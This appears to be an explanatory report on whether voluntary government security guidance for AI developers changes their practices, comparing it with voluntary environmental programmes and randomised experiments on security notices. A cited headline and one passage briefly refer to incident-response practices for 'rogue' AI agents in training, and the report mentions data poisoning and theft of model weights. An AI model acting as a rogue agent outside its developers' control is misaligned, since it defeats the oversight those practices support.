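# Does non-binding government security guidance change how AI developers build systems?

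## What non-binding security guidance is, and what would count as an effect

Non-binding security guidance is government advice on how to build or run computer systems securely, with no penalty for ignoring it. Governments publish such advice about passwords, email and software updates. Since 2023, cyber and intelligence agencies from 18 countries have also endorsed advice for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it is ordinary computer security. Some of it covers dangers specific to AI, such as an attacker corrupting the data a model learns from, or stealing a trained model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it up.

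A developer whose systems match the guidance may have followed it, but a customer may instead have demanded those measures, or the developer's engineers may already have been using them before any agency wrote them down. It is hard to judge whether guidance works mostly because these cases are hard to tell apart.

### The agencies

Two US security agencies issue guidance of this kind. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the security of civilian federal networks and advises everyone else. It can give orders only inside government. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters in June 2026, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence service that also has a cybersecurity mission.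 It launched a centre for AI security, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, to work with industry and universities. US agencies currently use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Their British counterpart is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC is the national technical authority for cyber security, so its advice carries weight but is not law. Jonathon Ellison, its director of national resilience, says in *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors* (2025) that the NCSC raises awareness and points organisations to trusted advice, while regulators deal with the firms that the law covers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) writes cyber security policy and proposes legislation. In June 2025 it also took over responsibility for the government's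 own cyber security from the Cabinet Office, as the trade association techUK reported in *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is not a security agency, but the security agencies build on its work. Its then director told a Senate committee that it is a "non-regulatory bureau" of the Commerce Department (Gallagher, in *The Partnership between NIST and the Private Sector*), and a 2014 Act of Congress authorises it to support voluntary, industry-led cybersecurity standards. The NCSC and CISA aligned their AI advice with NIST's framework for secure software development, and DSIT refers readers of its AI code to NIST's work on AI risk. NIST also deals with AI companies directly. Its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks,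 which include writing security guidelines and making voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems.

### Three texts for AI developers

The NCSC and CISA published the first joint text, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, on 27 November 2023. It divides its advice into four stages of an AI system's life. Secure design covers working out who might attack the system and how, and weighing security when choosing a model. Secure development covers suppliers, documentation and keeping track of data and models. Secure deployment covers protecting the infrastructure and the model, preparing for incidents and releasing responsibly. Secure operation and maintenance covers logging, monitoring, updates and sharing information.

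Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the Guidelines, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* (2023). Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the drafting. The list includes Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon or Meta.

CISA announced that the Guidelines apply to all types of AI systems, "not just frontier models", and the agencies wrote them primarily for firms that build products on a hosted model or reach someone else's model through an interface. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are only part of the intended audience. The wording is also loose in places. Much of the text describes a firm that already behaves well, with statements such as "You understand the value to your organisation of your AI-related assets", and an outsider can hardly check what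 a firm understands.

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on the Guidelines, and adherence to it is easier to check. DSIT developed it with the NCSC and published it on 31 January 2025 as the basis for a global standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute was to develop. It has 13 principles in five phases. Four of the phases resemble the stages in the 2023 Guidelines, and the fifth covers the end of a system's life, when an organisation disposes of the model and its data. As in formal standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but DSIT defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A developer therefore has to meet the "shall" provisions only if it wants to claim adherence to the Code.

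The newest text, which NIST, CISA and NSA published in October 2026, has a narrower audience. It sets out ten practices on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. It is for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). These are roughly the frontier developers and their outside testers. The practices are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*), and the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them, which is the usual wording for such advice (NSA, 2026).

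### From advice to statute

Advice is the mildest way a government can influence a developer's security. The stronger ways, in increasing order, are pledges, frameworks, contract terms, binding directives and statutes.

A pledge adds a public promise by the company. In July 2023 the US government set out voluntary commitments on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which several leading AI companies accepted. In the NCSC post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* (2023), Claire W presents the Guidelines as building on those commitments. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty, but critics can cite the specific commitment a company broke.

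A framework is a structured list of security outcomes and practices that an organisation can measure itself against. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the best-known example. Like a pledge, it is not binding, but a customer or a board can ask how a firm measures up to it and compare the answer with last year's.

Contract terms add material consequences, since a supplier that falls short can lose the sale, but the supplier can still decline the business. A binding operational directive leaves less choice. *DHS Binding Operational Directive (BOD)* defines it as a "compulsory direction" to departments and agencies of the US executive branch. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to repair security flaws in order of risk, with a three-day deadline for the worst. CISA offered the same text to every other organisation as a set of practical tools, so the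 directive that binds civilian agencies is only advice to an AI company.

Private companies may also have to meet the substance of such orders as a condition of doing business with the government. The directive does not apply to federal contractors, as the law firm Wiley explained in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that support or run their systems. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, responded by making its own updated rules on security flaws mandatory by 7 December 2026.

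A directive can be binding without carrying a penalty. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that an earlier directive, issued in 2021, set deadlines for repairing flaws that attackers were already exploiting and required agencies to report their progress, but agencies that missed the deadlines faced no penalty. Those agencies had a legal duty and a supervisor who could see whether they met it. If they complied more than private firms did, the reason could be the duty, the reporting or both, but not fear of a fine.

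Law that regulators enforce is at the far end of the range. In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services and some digital providers. Ellison calls them the country's only cross-sector cyber legislation. In Kyle (2025), *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI*, Britain's then science secretary promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", but presented the AI code as voluntary.

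### Five levels of change

People who say that guidance "worked" can mean different things, so it helps to separate five levels of change, from developers' knowledge of the advice to the harm attackers do.

| Level | What changes | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People at the developer know that the guidance exists | An engineer hears about the 2023 Guidelines at their launch, to which the NCSC invited 100 partners |
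| Endorsement | The developer or its representatives express agreement | A company tells DSIT that it supports the planned AI code |
| Written policy | The developer adopts a rule or publishes a document | A developer publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy: how outsiders can report a security flaw, and what the company will do about it |
| Built practice | Engineers build or run systems differently | A developer releases cryptographic hashes with its model, short fingerprints that let a recipient check that nobody has altered the files |
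| Security outcome | Attackers succeed less often, or do less damage | Fewer intruders get away with model weights |

The disclosure policy and the hashes are both "shall" provisions of the UK code, and an outsider can look for either. Finding them doesn't establish that security practice has changed, because a developer can publish a disclosure policy and leave the reports it receives unread. There is even less evidence at the bottom level of the table, because a developer may not know that someone has copied its weights and has reasons to keep quiet if it does. Yet governments care about that level, and Kyle justified the British plan by the prospect of fewer and less damaging cyber attacks.

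Endorsement of guidance is much easier to collect than evidence of its effect. DSIT received 123 responses to its 2024 consultation, and 80% of respondents supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, according to its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Those respondents had chosen to take part, and some were industry associations answering for their members. They could also support a code for the industry without committing to follow it.

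Doctors also receive guidelines that they may disregard, and medicine has a longer history of measuring the gap between knowing about guidance and following it. *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System* uses a model in which a clinician becomes aware of a recommendation, agrees with it, adopts it, and then adheres to it. Adoption here means intending to use the practice, while adherence is what an observer can record. *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital* reports that 92% of surveyed doctors at a teaching hospital in Khartoum knew of the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% said they used them, but only 38% adhered to them. Results from one hospital can't be used to estimate how often AI companies follow the guidance they know about, but they are a reason to distrust surveys that measure only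 awareness or stated use.

A firm does not have to reach the levels in order. A developer that had secured its model weights by 2022 had the built practice before the Guidelines existed, and would still have it if nobody there ever read them. The level a firm has reached therefore doesn't measure the effect of guidance, which is the difference between what the firm does and what it would have done without the guidance.

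### The counterfactual and the selection effect

The counterfactual is what a company would have done if the guidance had never been published. Nobody can observe this, so researchers estimate it, usually from other companies or from the same company at an earlier date. Both methods go wrong easily, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose 100 firms sell similar software and 20 of them sign a pledge to adopt a security practice. Researchers count the firms that have the practice just before the pledge and again a year later.

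| | Before the pledge | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signers | 16 firms (80%) | 17 firms (85%) | +5 points |
| 80 non-signers | 32 firms (40%) | 36 firms (45%) | +5 points |

A sponsor of the pledge could truthfully announce that 85% of signers have the practice, compared with 45% of other firms. This 40-point gap is not evidence that the pledge worked, because it was just as large before anyone signed. Firms that had already done the work were more willing to promise it. This is a selection effect, which can lead people to mistakenly credit a programme for differences that existed because better companies chose to join.

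The sponsor could drop the comparison and report that signers improved by five points in a year. That figure is also true, and it is no better as evidence, since the non-signers improved by five points without the pledge. A new product or a frightening attack elsewhere might have moved the whole industry. Subtracting one change from the other gives the usual estimate of the pledge's effect on those who signed:

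(85 − 80) − (45 − 40) = 0 points.

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It assumes that, without the pledge, signers would have changed by as much as non-signers did. That assumption could fail because only four signers lacked the practice at the start, which left them little room to change as a group. One of those four adopted it, compared with four of the 48 non-signers without it. The adoption rate among firms that lacked the practice was therefore three times as high for signers (a quarter against a twelfth), but this result depends on one firm and deserves little confidence either way. The calculation would also miss a real effect if some signers adopted the practice in the months before the pledge so that they could sign it honestly, because the first count would already include them.

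The pledge may also influence non-signers. Customers who hear of it might start asking every supplier for the practice. Some of the non-signers' five-point change would then be due to the pledge, and subtracting it would remove part of the effect being measured. So the zero in the example means the comparison detected no effect on signers beyond any effect on everyone else, which doesn't prove that the pledge did nothing.

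AI guidance is harder to study than this imaginary pledge. The agencies released it to everybody on the same day, so no obvious group of developers lacked it, and there are very few frontier developers to compare. The influence also probably runs in both directions. Companies that train leading models helped to write the 2023 Guidelines, and the relevant publications that DSIT lists for the UK code's principles include documents by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. If one of those companies now follows a principle, the agencies may have learned the practice from the company. Comparing the Guidelines' listed contributors with Amazon and Meta, which are not on the list, would not solve the problem, because firms with more developed security teams may have been more likely to contribute.

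Claire W wrote at the launch that the NCSC and CISA would review the Guidelines regularly and welcomed feedback on how organisations had implemented them. But giving feedback is also voluntary, and a firm that has implemented any of the guidance has more reason to respond than one that has not.

The most informative evidence therefore comes largely from outside AI: experiments that randomly assign advice or requests, measurements of how websites respond to published advice, and cases where a government required a measure of some organisations but only recommended it to others. Surveys, audits, signers' progress reports and scorecards of AI developers' disclosures address the question more directly but are more prone to selection bias, and many of them cover only written policy. Incidents and inspections of AI systems in use can show what developers built, but usually not why.

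## Why a company might follow advice it is free to ignore

Much of the harm from poor security falls on people other than the company that would have to pay to improve it. In the usual economic account, a company adopts a security measure when it costs less than the losses the company expects to avoid, ignoring losses to others. Guidance with no penalty attached has to work by changing the company's costs, its expected losses or its estimate of either.

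### The company's sum

Suppose a software supplier could spend £1.0m on a measure that would prevent one kind of break-in. Without the measure, there is a 6% chance of a break-in that would cost the supplier £10m, so the measure saves it an expected £0.6m. The measure would also save the supplier's customers and other people an expected £2.0m. The total expected benefit is £2.6m, but the supplier itself would end up £0.4m worse off, so it declines.

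Several changes would reverse its answer:

| Situation | Cost of the measure | Loss the supplier expects to avoid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside influence | £1.0m | £0.6m | Declines (£0.4m worse off) |
| Guidance includes a ready-made design that halves the cost | £0.5m | £0.6m | Adopts (£0.1m better off) |
| Supplier is liable for a quarter of others' losses | £1.0m | £0.6m + £0.5m = £1.1m | Adopts (£0.1m better off) |
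| A rule gives a supplier without the measure a 10% chance of a £5m fine | £1.0m | £0.6m + £0.5m = £1.1m | Adopts (£0.1m better off) |

The guidance works here only because the measure was already fairly close to paying for itself. If the measure had cost £2.0m and the guidance had halved that, the supplier would still have declined, even though the supplier and others together would have gained from it. A government could change that decision by raising the fine or the supplier's share of liability, but an adviser can do neither. If the measure had cost £0.5m, the supplier would have bought it without the guidance. Advice that works by cutting costs should therefore matter most for measures that are slightly too expensive for the company, and least where most of the harm falls on others.

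Competition can widen the gap. *COMMAND* (Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan, 2022) argues that vendors spend too little on security because others bear part of the risk and buyers can't easily judge how secure a product is. A vendor that fixes a flaw at the expense of speed may lose sales to one that doesn't, whereas a mandate imposes the same burden on both. In the paper's simulated contests between attackers and defenders, the defenders lost nothing in about 65% of scenarios without a mandate, and in about 73% when every defender had to spend 10% of its assets on security. The simulation assumes that this spending makes attacks more expensive, so it illustrates the argument for mandates but doesn't test whether real ones work.

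### How advice could work without force

Non-binding advice could still influence a supplier by providing information or a shared reference, or through pressure from buyers, concern for its reputation or fear of regulation. Each would leave different evidence.

Guidance may contain information the supplier lacked. If it convinces the supplier that the chance of a break-in is 12% rather than 6%, the expected saving doubles to £1.2m and the supplier adopts the measure. Such changes should come soon after publication, include measures that no customer or official can see, and be largest at companies that knew least. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), likewise expected the largest changes among the worst polluters, since they had the most to learn. But they also cite a study of 16 facilities by Nash and Howard, who found that a chemical industry code had most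 influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. A company may therefore need some expertise before it can use advice.

A published text also gives engineers and suppliers a shared reference. This saves money because they no longer have to negotiate every requirement, and a security team can cite a government agency when it asks for a budget. In time, a recommended practice may become a normal part of the job that nobody budgets for separately. The best evidence that guidance works this way would be companies adopting the same arbitrary details from it. Many engineers could independently decide to keep better records of their training data, but they would be unlikely to choose the same headings and deadlines by chance. We would also expect suppliers to start building the practice into their products, which would change even companies that have never read the guidance.

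Buyers can make up the £0.4m. If a large customer asks for the measure and its business is worth more than that in profit, the supplier will agree. Companies that sell to governments and banks are therefore likely to act before those that sell to consumers, starting with measures that buyers can check. They are likely to act when buyers ask, which may be years after the guidance is published.

A company's reputation matters to a wider audience, including investors, journalists and possible recruits. Concern for reputation should affect well-known companies most, and encourage visible measures more than hidden ones. It also gives a company a reason to publish a policy and do nothing more. King and Lenox describe how a voluntary standard can act as a "smoke screen" because outsiders find it harder to identify and press bad performers once every member displays the same badge. Companies may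 value that protection. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one US chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis than before it, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. A company can therefore benefit from joining a shared programme even if the programme doesn't change what members do.

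A company that fears regulation may act early to help prevent a law or prepare for it. British companies have some reason to expect regulation. A commentator quoted in RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms despite ministerial* (2026) said that the country's cyber policy often goes from consultation to a code of practice, then "some sort of voluntary pledge, and then regulation". If this fear drives companies, they should do more when a law looks likely than when it doesn't, and those with the most to lose from the law should act first. Some companies may also fear lawsuits, since a court can use published guidance as a measure of reasonable care.

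Small influences can add up. Suppose that guidance cuts the cost of the measure only to £0.8m, and that a supplier without the measure has a 5% chance of losing a customer worth £5m. Neither is enough alone, but together they bring the cost down to £0.8m and the expected saving up to £0.85m, so the supplier adopts the measure. A researcher who studied only suppliers with no such customer would find that the guidance had no effect.

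### What voluntary environmental programmes achieved

Voluntary environmental programmes offer researchers better comparison groups than voluntary cybersecurity programmes do. Since 1987, US factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore measure both groups in the same way, before and after a programme begins. Nobody keeps a comparable register of security practices or break-ins at software companies.

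In 1989, the US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, one of the best-studied programmes. The industry's reputation was poor after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes with more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

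King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and line of business. In 1990, members were larger and better known than non-members, but they also polluted more for their lines of business. Selection can therefore also bring in worse companies, which have more need to appear responsible.

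From 1990 to 1996, the members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a measure whose yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore urged caution about the claim that membership did harm, but found no evidence that it helped.

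Meanwhile the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%, which a sponsor could easily have presented as a success for the programme. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, the comparison with non-members understates the programme's effect. The study also covered only emissions, and members may have done better on other parts of the codes, such as worker safety.

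The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme, which ran from 1991 to 1995, was closer to government guidance. According to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), the agency wrote to chief executives asking them to help reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They got publicity and certificates, and those that refused or dropped out faced no penalty. The EPA reported that it had reached the 50% goal in 1994. However, it measured the reduction from 1988, three years before the programme started, so the total included cuts that companies had made before the EPA asked for them.

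Researchers disagree about how much of the rest to credit to 33/50, and *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews their conflicting results. Khanna and Damon estimated that participation reduced releases by about 28% in the first three years. Vidovic and Khanna found that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme began. Gamper-Rabindran found that the apparent benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when she left out two ozone-depleting chemicals, which companies had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol.

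In their 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna tried to separate the effect of commitment from that of publicity. Among 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies, they compared those that had made their own commitments with those that had not. Releases fell over the period, but a facility's commitment was not associated with the decline. This is good evidence that a facility's promise added little, but weaker evidence that the parent company's promise did, because a company could keep its promise by making cuts at any of its sites.

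*Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* has a more favourable result. It reports that participants in 33/50 were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution prevention practices, after allowing for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that companies joined 33/50 to obtain lighter enforcement, deter boycotts and forestall regulation, but no evidence that they joined to attract environmentally minded customers. Coglianese and Nash add that participants did receive fewer inspections, although the EPA had not offered this. They also note that the agency had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals before it launched the programme. Without the prospect of a law, the same letters and certificates might have achieved less.

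Across many voluntary programmes, the average effect is small. A meta-analysis of more than 30,000 firms by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found that non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants, as reported in Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). A review of case studies in Resources (2007) was more favourable, but estimated that such programmes probably cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions by at most about 5%. It also found that bigger incentives attracted more participants without making each of them do much more. Participation is often low. Coglianese and Nash report that the EPA's Performance Track, which offered recognition and some regulatory relief, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have joined.

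### Whether outside verification helps

Defenders of voluntary programmes reply that these averages mix serious schemes with empty ones. In many of the disappointing programmes, companies assessed their own performance. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous governance did more to improve participants' environmental performance. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly writes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they also draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

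The usual example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its environmental impact. An outside auditor can certify that a site meets it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* compares thousands of US manufacturing sites and reports that the standard attracted cleaner companies, which then improved further after adopting it. The size and significance of the improvement varied considerably with the comparison group. Other gains from certification look modest. Coglianese and Nash cite work by Prakash and Potoski in which certified sites were out of compliance with regulations for an average of only one week less than other sites.

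Responsible Care later provided a more direct test, because from 2005 it required members to get outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

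These results are compatible with the meta-analysis. Programmes with strict governance may attract companies that would have improved anyway, which would make those programmes look more effective than they are when compared with others. A programme's effect also depends on what its auditors check. Responsible Care's auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but certification did not require any particular level of emissions, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explained in a 2013 draft of the emissions study. AI guidance would have the same weakness if auditors confirmed that a developer had a process for protecting model weights but did not test it by trying to steal them.

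### How far AI developers differ

Chemical manufacturers in the 1990s may be a poor guide to how frontier AI developers respond to advice. Frontier AI developers are few, rich and in regular contact with the agencies, and several have contributed to the guidance they are asked to follow. Some of these differences make advice more likely to work, but others make it redundant.

Fear of regulation is a stronger reason to follow guidance in an industry with few companies. Suppose that if a whole industry adopted a measure, the chance of a law that would cost each company £5m would fall by ten percentage points. In an industry of 100 similar companies, each contributes a tenth of a point, worth £5,000 to it, and will be tempted to leave the work to the others. In an industry of five, each contributes two points, worth £100,000, which would narrow the £0.4m gap in the example but not close it.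 With so few companies, a laggard is also easier to spot, and an accident at one is more likely to damage the rest.

King and Lenox discuss nuclear power, an industry with few companies where self-regulation seems to have succeeded. Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear operators' own safety body, and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But the operators faced little economic competition, and they answered to a powerful regulator. The institute twice gave its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers are also few in number, but they compete hard, and neither CISA nor the NCSC can shut one down for ignoring the 2023 Guidelines.

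A developer's wealth matters less than it seems to. A measure that costs £1.0m and saves the developer only £0.6m is a net loss, even if the developer can easily afford it. Wealth does change the amount at stake. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model loses more if someone steals the weights, so it has good reason to protect them with or without advice. It can also pay for its own security experts, who are less likely to learn something new from a public document. Liability should work better on a rich company than on a poor one, because a poor company can go bankrupt before it has paid for the harm it caused.

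Regular contact with agencies gives developers information that the agencies would not publish, such as details of a current attack, and lets officials ask why a company has not acted. Both should make advice more effective, though the published text may add little to what developers have heard in private. Contact can also bring a company goodwill that its practices don't justify. The lighter inspections of 33/50 participants illustrate this risk.

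Companies that help write guidance can remove impractical demands, which makes the rest easier to follow. They can also steer it towards measures they already have, in which case complying changes hardly anything. If anyone learned something new from the 2023 Guidelines, it was probably smaller developers and firms that build on other companies' models, which had no part in the drafting and had fewer experts of their own.

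## Experiments on advice, requests and legal demands

A randomised experiment avoids the selection effect because researchers choose at random who receives a message. They have run such experiments on programmers, website owners and network operators, and in most of them they checked what people built or repaired instead of asking them. The trials tested interventions such as an instruction to a programmer, a message about a particular flaw, a letter that cites the law or a public ranking of companies. These are narrower than an agency's published guidance, which none of the trials randomised.

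### Instructions to programmers

A website that stores passwords in readable form exposes all of them if someone steals the database. The standard remedy is to run each password through a one-way function and store only the result. Free software does this, and security experts have recommended it for decades.

In laboratory studies in 2017 and 2018, researchers asked computer science students to write code to store passwords, and told only some of them that it should be secure. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) report in *A Password-Storage Field Study with Freelance Developers* that none of the students who weren't told this stored the passwords securely. Many students said they would have done so for a real company. The researchers therefore posed as a client who wanted a social networking site and hired freelance programmers (The Register, 2019). The freelancers behaved much like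 the students and did not store passwords securely unless told to.

*Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that 17 freelancers delivered secure code and 25 did not, counting those with and without the instruction. Some used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Others trusted outdated methods such as MD5, so they may have believed that they had protected the passwords. An instruction that names the right function would help such a programmer more than a request to "be secure". The sample was too small to answer some of the researchers' other questions.

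Every programmer in these studies could have looked up the standard advice, but those given no instruction rarely used it. If AI engineers work the same way, guidance will change a product mainly when someone at the company writes it into the task. According to the same article, programmers at companies also take shortcuts unless their employer's procedures make this difficult.

### Messages about a particular flaw

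Researchers can scan the internet for a known flaw, write to a random selection of the affected owners, and scan again later. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a trial in which researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications. The reports led to a marginal but statistically significant increase in repairs over a control group, and 74.5% of the applications were still exploitable after a month.

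Delivery was the main obstacle, since only 2,064 reports (5.8%) reached their recipients. Owners who read a report made a repair about 40% of the time. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 2.3% of reports led a reader to make a repair. The 40% may reflect a selection effect, because people who open a stranger's email about security are probably more careful than those who don't.

Repeat notices have not reliably helped. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) found that they had no effect and another team found a small one, according to the review *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020). In the 2016 paper's survey, 46% of respondents already knew about the flaw before they were notified, so something other than a lack of information had kept them from fixing it. Some recipients also think the repair is someone else's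 job. Web hosting companies interviewed for *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that flaws in a web application were the customer's responsibility. An AI developer and a firm that builds a product on its model could likewise each treat a flaw as the other's responsibility.

A trial by Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), reported in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, is closer to the problem AI guidance has to solve. Source address validation is a filter that stops computers on a network from sending traffic under a false return address. Attackers use false addresses to flood victims elsewhere with traffic, so the operator pays for the filter while other people get most of the benefit.

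The researchers identified 2,320 operators in 118 countries that lacked the filter, and compared eight combinations of channel and wording with a control group. Messages went privately to the operator, to a public mailing list for network operators, or to the national computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates a country's response to security incidents. Some messages compared the operator with its peers or appealed to its sense of reciprocity. In Brazil a leading CERT, NIC.br, sent the message itself, the closest any of these trials came to a government sender.

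None of the messages worked better than sending nothing. Failed delivery does not seem to be the reason, because a follow-up survey found that the messages mostly reached the staff responsible. Those who had not installed the filter cited a lack of time and expertise, and about half of the respondents said they planned to install it. The measurements were noisy because they relied on faulty devices inside each network that could disappear between scans. Random assignment keeps that noise from favouring one group, but a small effect would have been hard to detect.

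Weaker studies of the same filter had reported more encouraging results. *Private and Public Information Disclosure to Improve Cybersecurity* (Tuttobene, 2018) found that 13.3% of networks installed it after a private notice and 16.2% after a notice combined with publicity, compared with none in the control group. But Tuttobene assigned whole countries to each group without full randomisation, and the result depends on ten networks. An earlier study credited notices with raising installation rates by about 50%, but it had no control group, and Lone and colleagues found that some operators in every group installed the filter, including those that received no notice.

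*Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes warnings about a flaw in the internet's address system. The researchers sent them through 168 national response teams and showed each team how it compared with the others. Owners fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains and 53.59% of the vulnerable servers. These totals include repairs that owners would have made anyway, so they overstate the effect of the warnings.

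Stronger pressure has produced much higher repair rates. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied internet providers that cut vulnerable customers off from the network until they had fixed the problem. According to Lone and colleagues, about 87% of customers fixed it, although the flaw endangered other people and customers could easily leave the quarantine without fixing it. Customers may have had an easier repair to make than network operators, so pressure may not explain the whole difference between 87% and nothing.

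### Letters that name the law

Maass and colleagues directly tested the effect of legal wording. They looked for German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for tracking visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. A German court had ruled that leaving this setting off broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. They found this fault on 12.7% of about 1.3 million sites.

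The experiment covered 4,594 owners. All except a control group received a letter or an email from a private individual, a university computer science group or a university law group. The message described the fault as a privacy problem, a breach of the GDPR, or a breach that could lead to a fine, although none of the senders could impose fines. The table shows how many owners had fixed the fault about a month later, before any reminder was sent.

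| Message | Owners who fixed the fault | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 7.0% | |
| Harms visitors' privacy | 30.4% | +23.4 points |
| Breaks the GDPR | 43.4% | +36.4 points |
| Breaks the GDPR and could lead to a fine | 49.9% | +42.9 points |

A specific request that didn't mention the law therefore achieved more than half of the largest gain. Citing the GDPR added 13 points, and mentioning fines added another 6.5. After reminders, the overall rate rose to 56.6%, against 9.2% in the control group. However, the researchers had mistakenly included the warning about fines in every reminder letter to the law group, so the figures from before the reminders are a better guide to the effect of wording.

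The channel and the sender also mattered. Before the reminder, 44.4% of owners who were sent letters acted, compared with 33.7% of those who were sent emails. The rate was 45.0% for the law group, 40.1% for the private individual and 38.6% for the computer scientists, though only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant. A letter from the law group that mentioned fines had the highest rate, at 60.6%, and an email from the computer scientists about privacy had the lowest, at 18.0%.

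Owners trusted the private individual less than the computer scientists but responded to both at similar rates. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients may consider whether a sender could cause them legal trouble, but the study did not test this. That explanation would fit several earlier studies, which did not find that a well-known sender made any difference.

Most of the owners who responded did so within seven to ten days, after which repairs slowed sharply. Seven months after the study ended, only 3.5% of the corrected sites had gone back to the faulty setting.

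The law applied equally to everyone in this experiment, including the control group and the owners whose message mentioned only privacy. The researchers varied whether a message mentioned the law, so the extra 13 points measure the effect of reminding people about a duty they already had, not what a government would gain by turning advice into law. Only 7.0% of the control group complied during a month when the law and Google's instructions were public but nobody wrote to them. Of the owners who answered a later survey, only 12.7% had known that the setting was off.

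### Public rankings

A company may ignore a private message but care about what its customers can see. He, Lee and colleagues tested this on 7,919 US organisations in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (2016). They used outgoing spam as a sign of poor security, because most spam comes from computers that criminals have taken over.

The researchers put similar organisations into groups of three. In each group, one received nothing, one received a private report on its spam and its rank among its peers, and one received a similar report with a notice that anyone could look up its results on a public website. According to Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, the private reports had no effect over six months. Publicity affected only the top quarter of spammers, which cut their output by a third. An effect confined to one subgroup is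 weaker evidence than an effect on the whole sample, but the pattern makes sense because organisations with little spam had little to be ashamed of.

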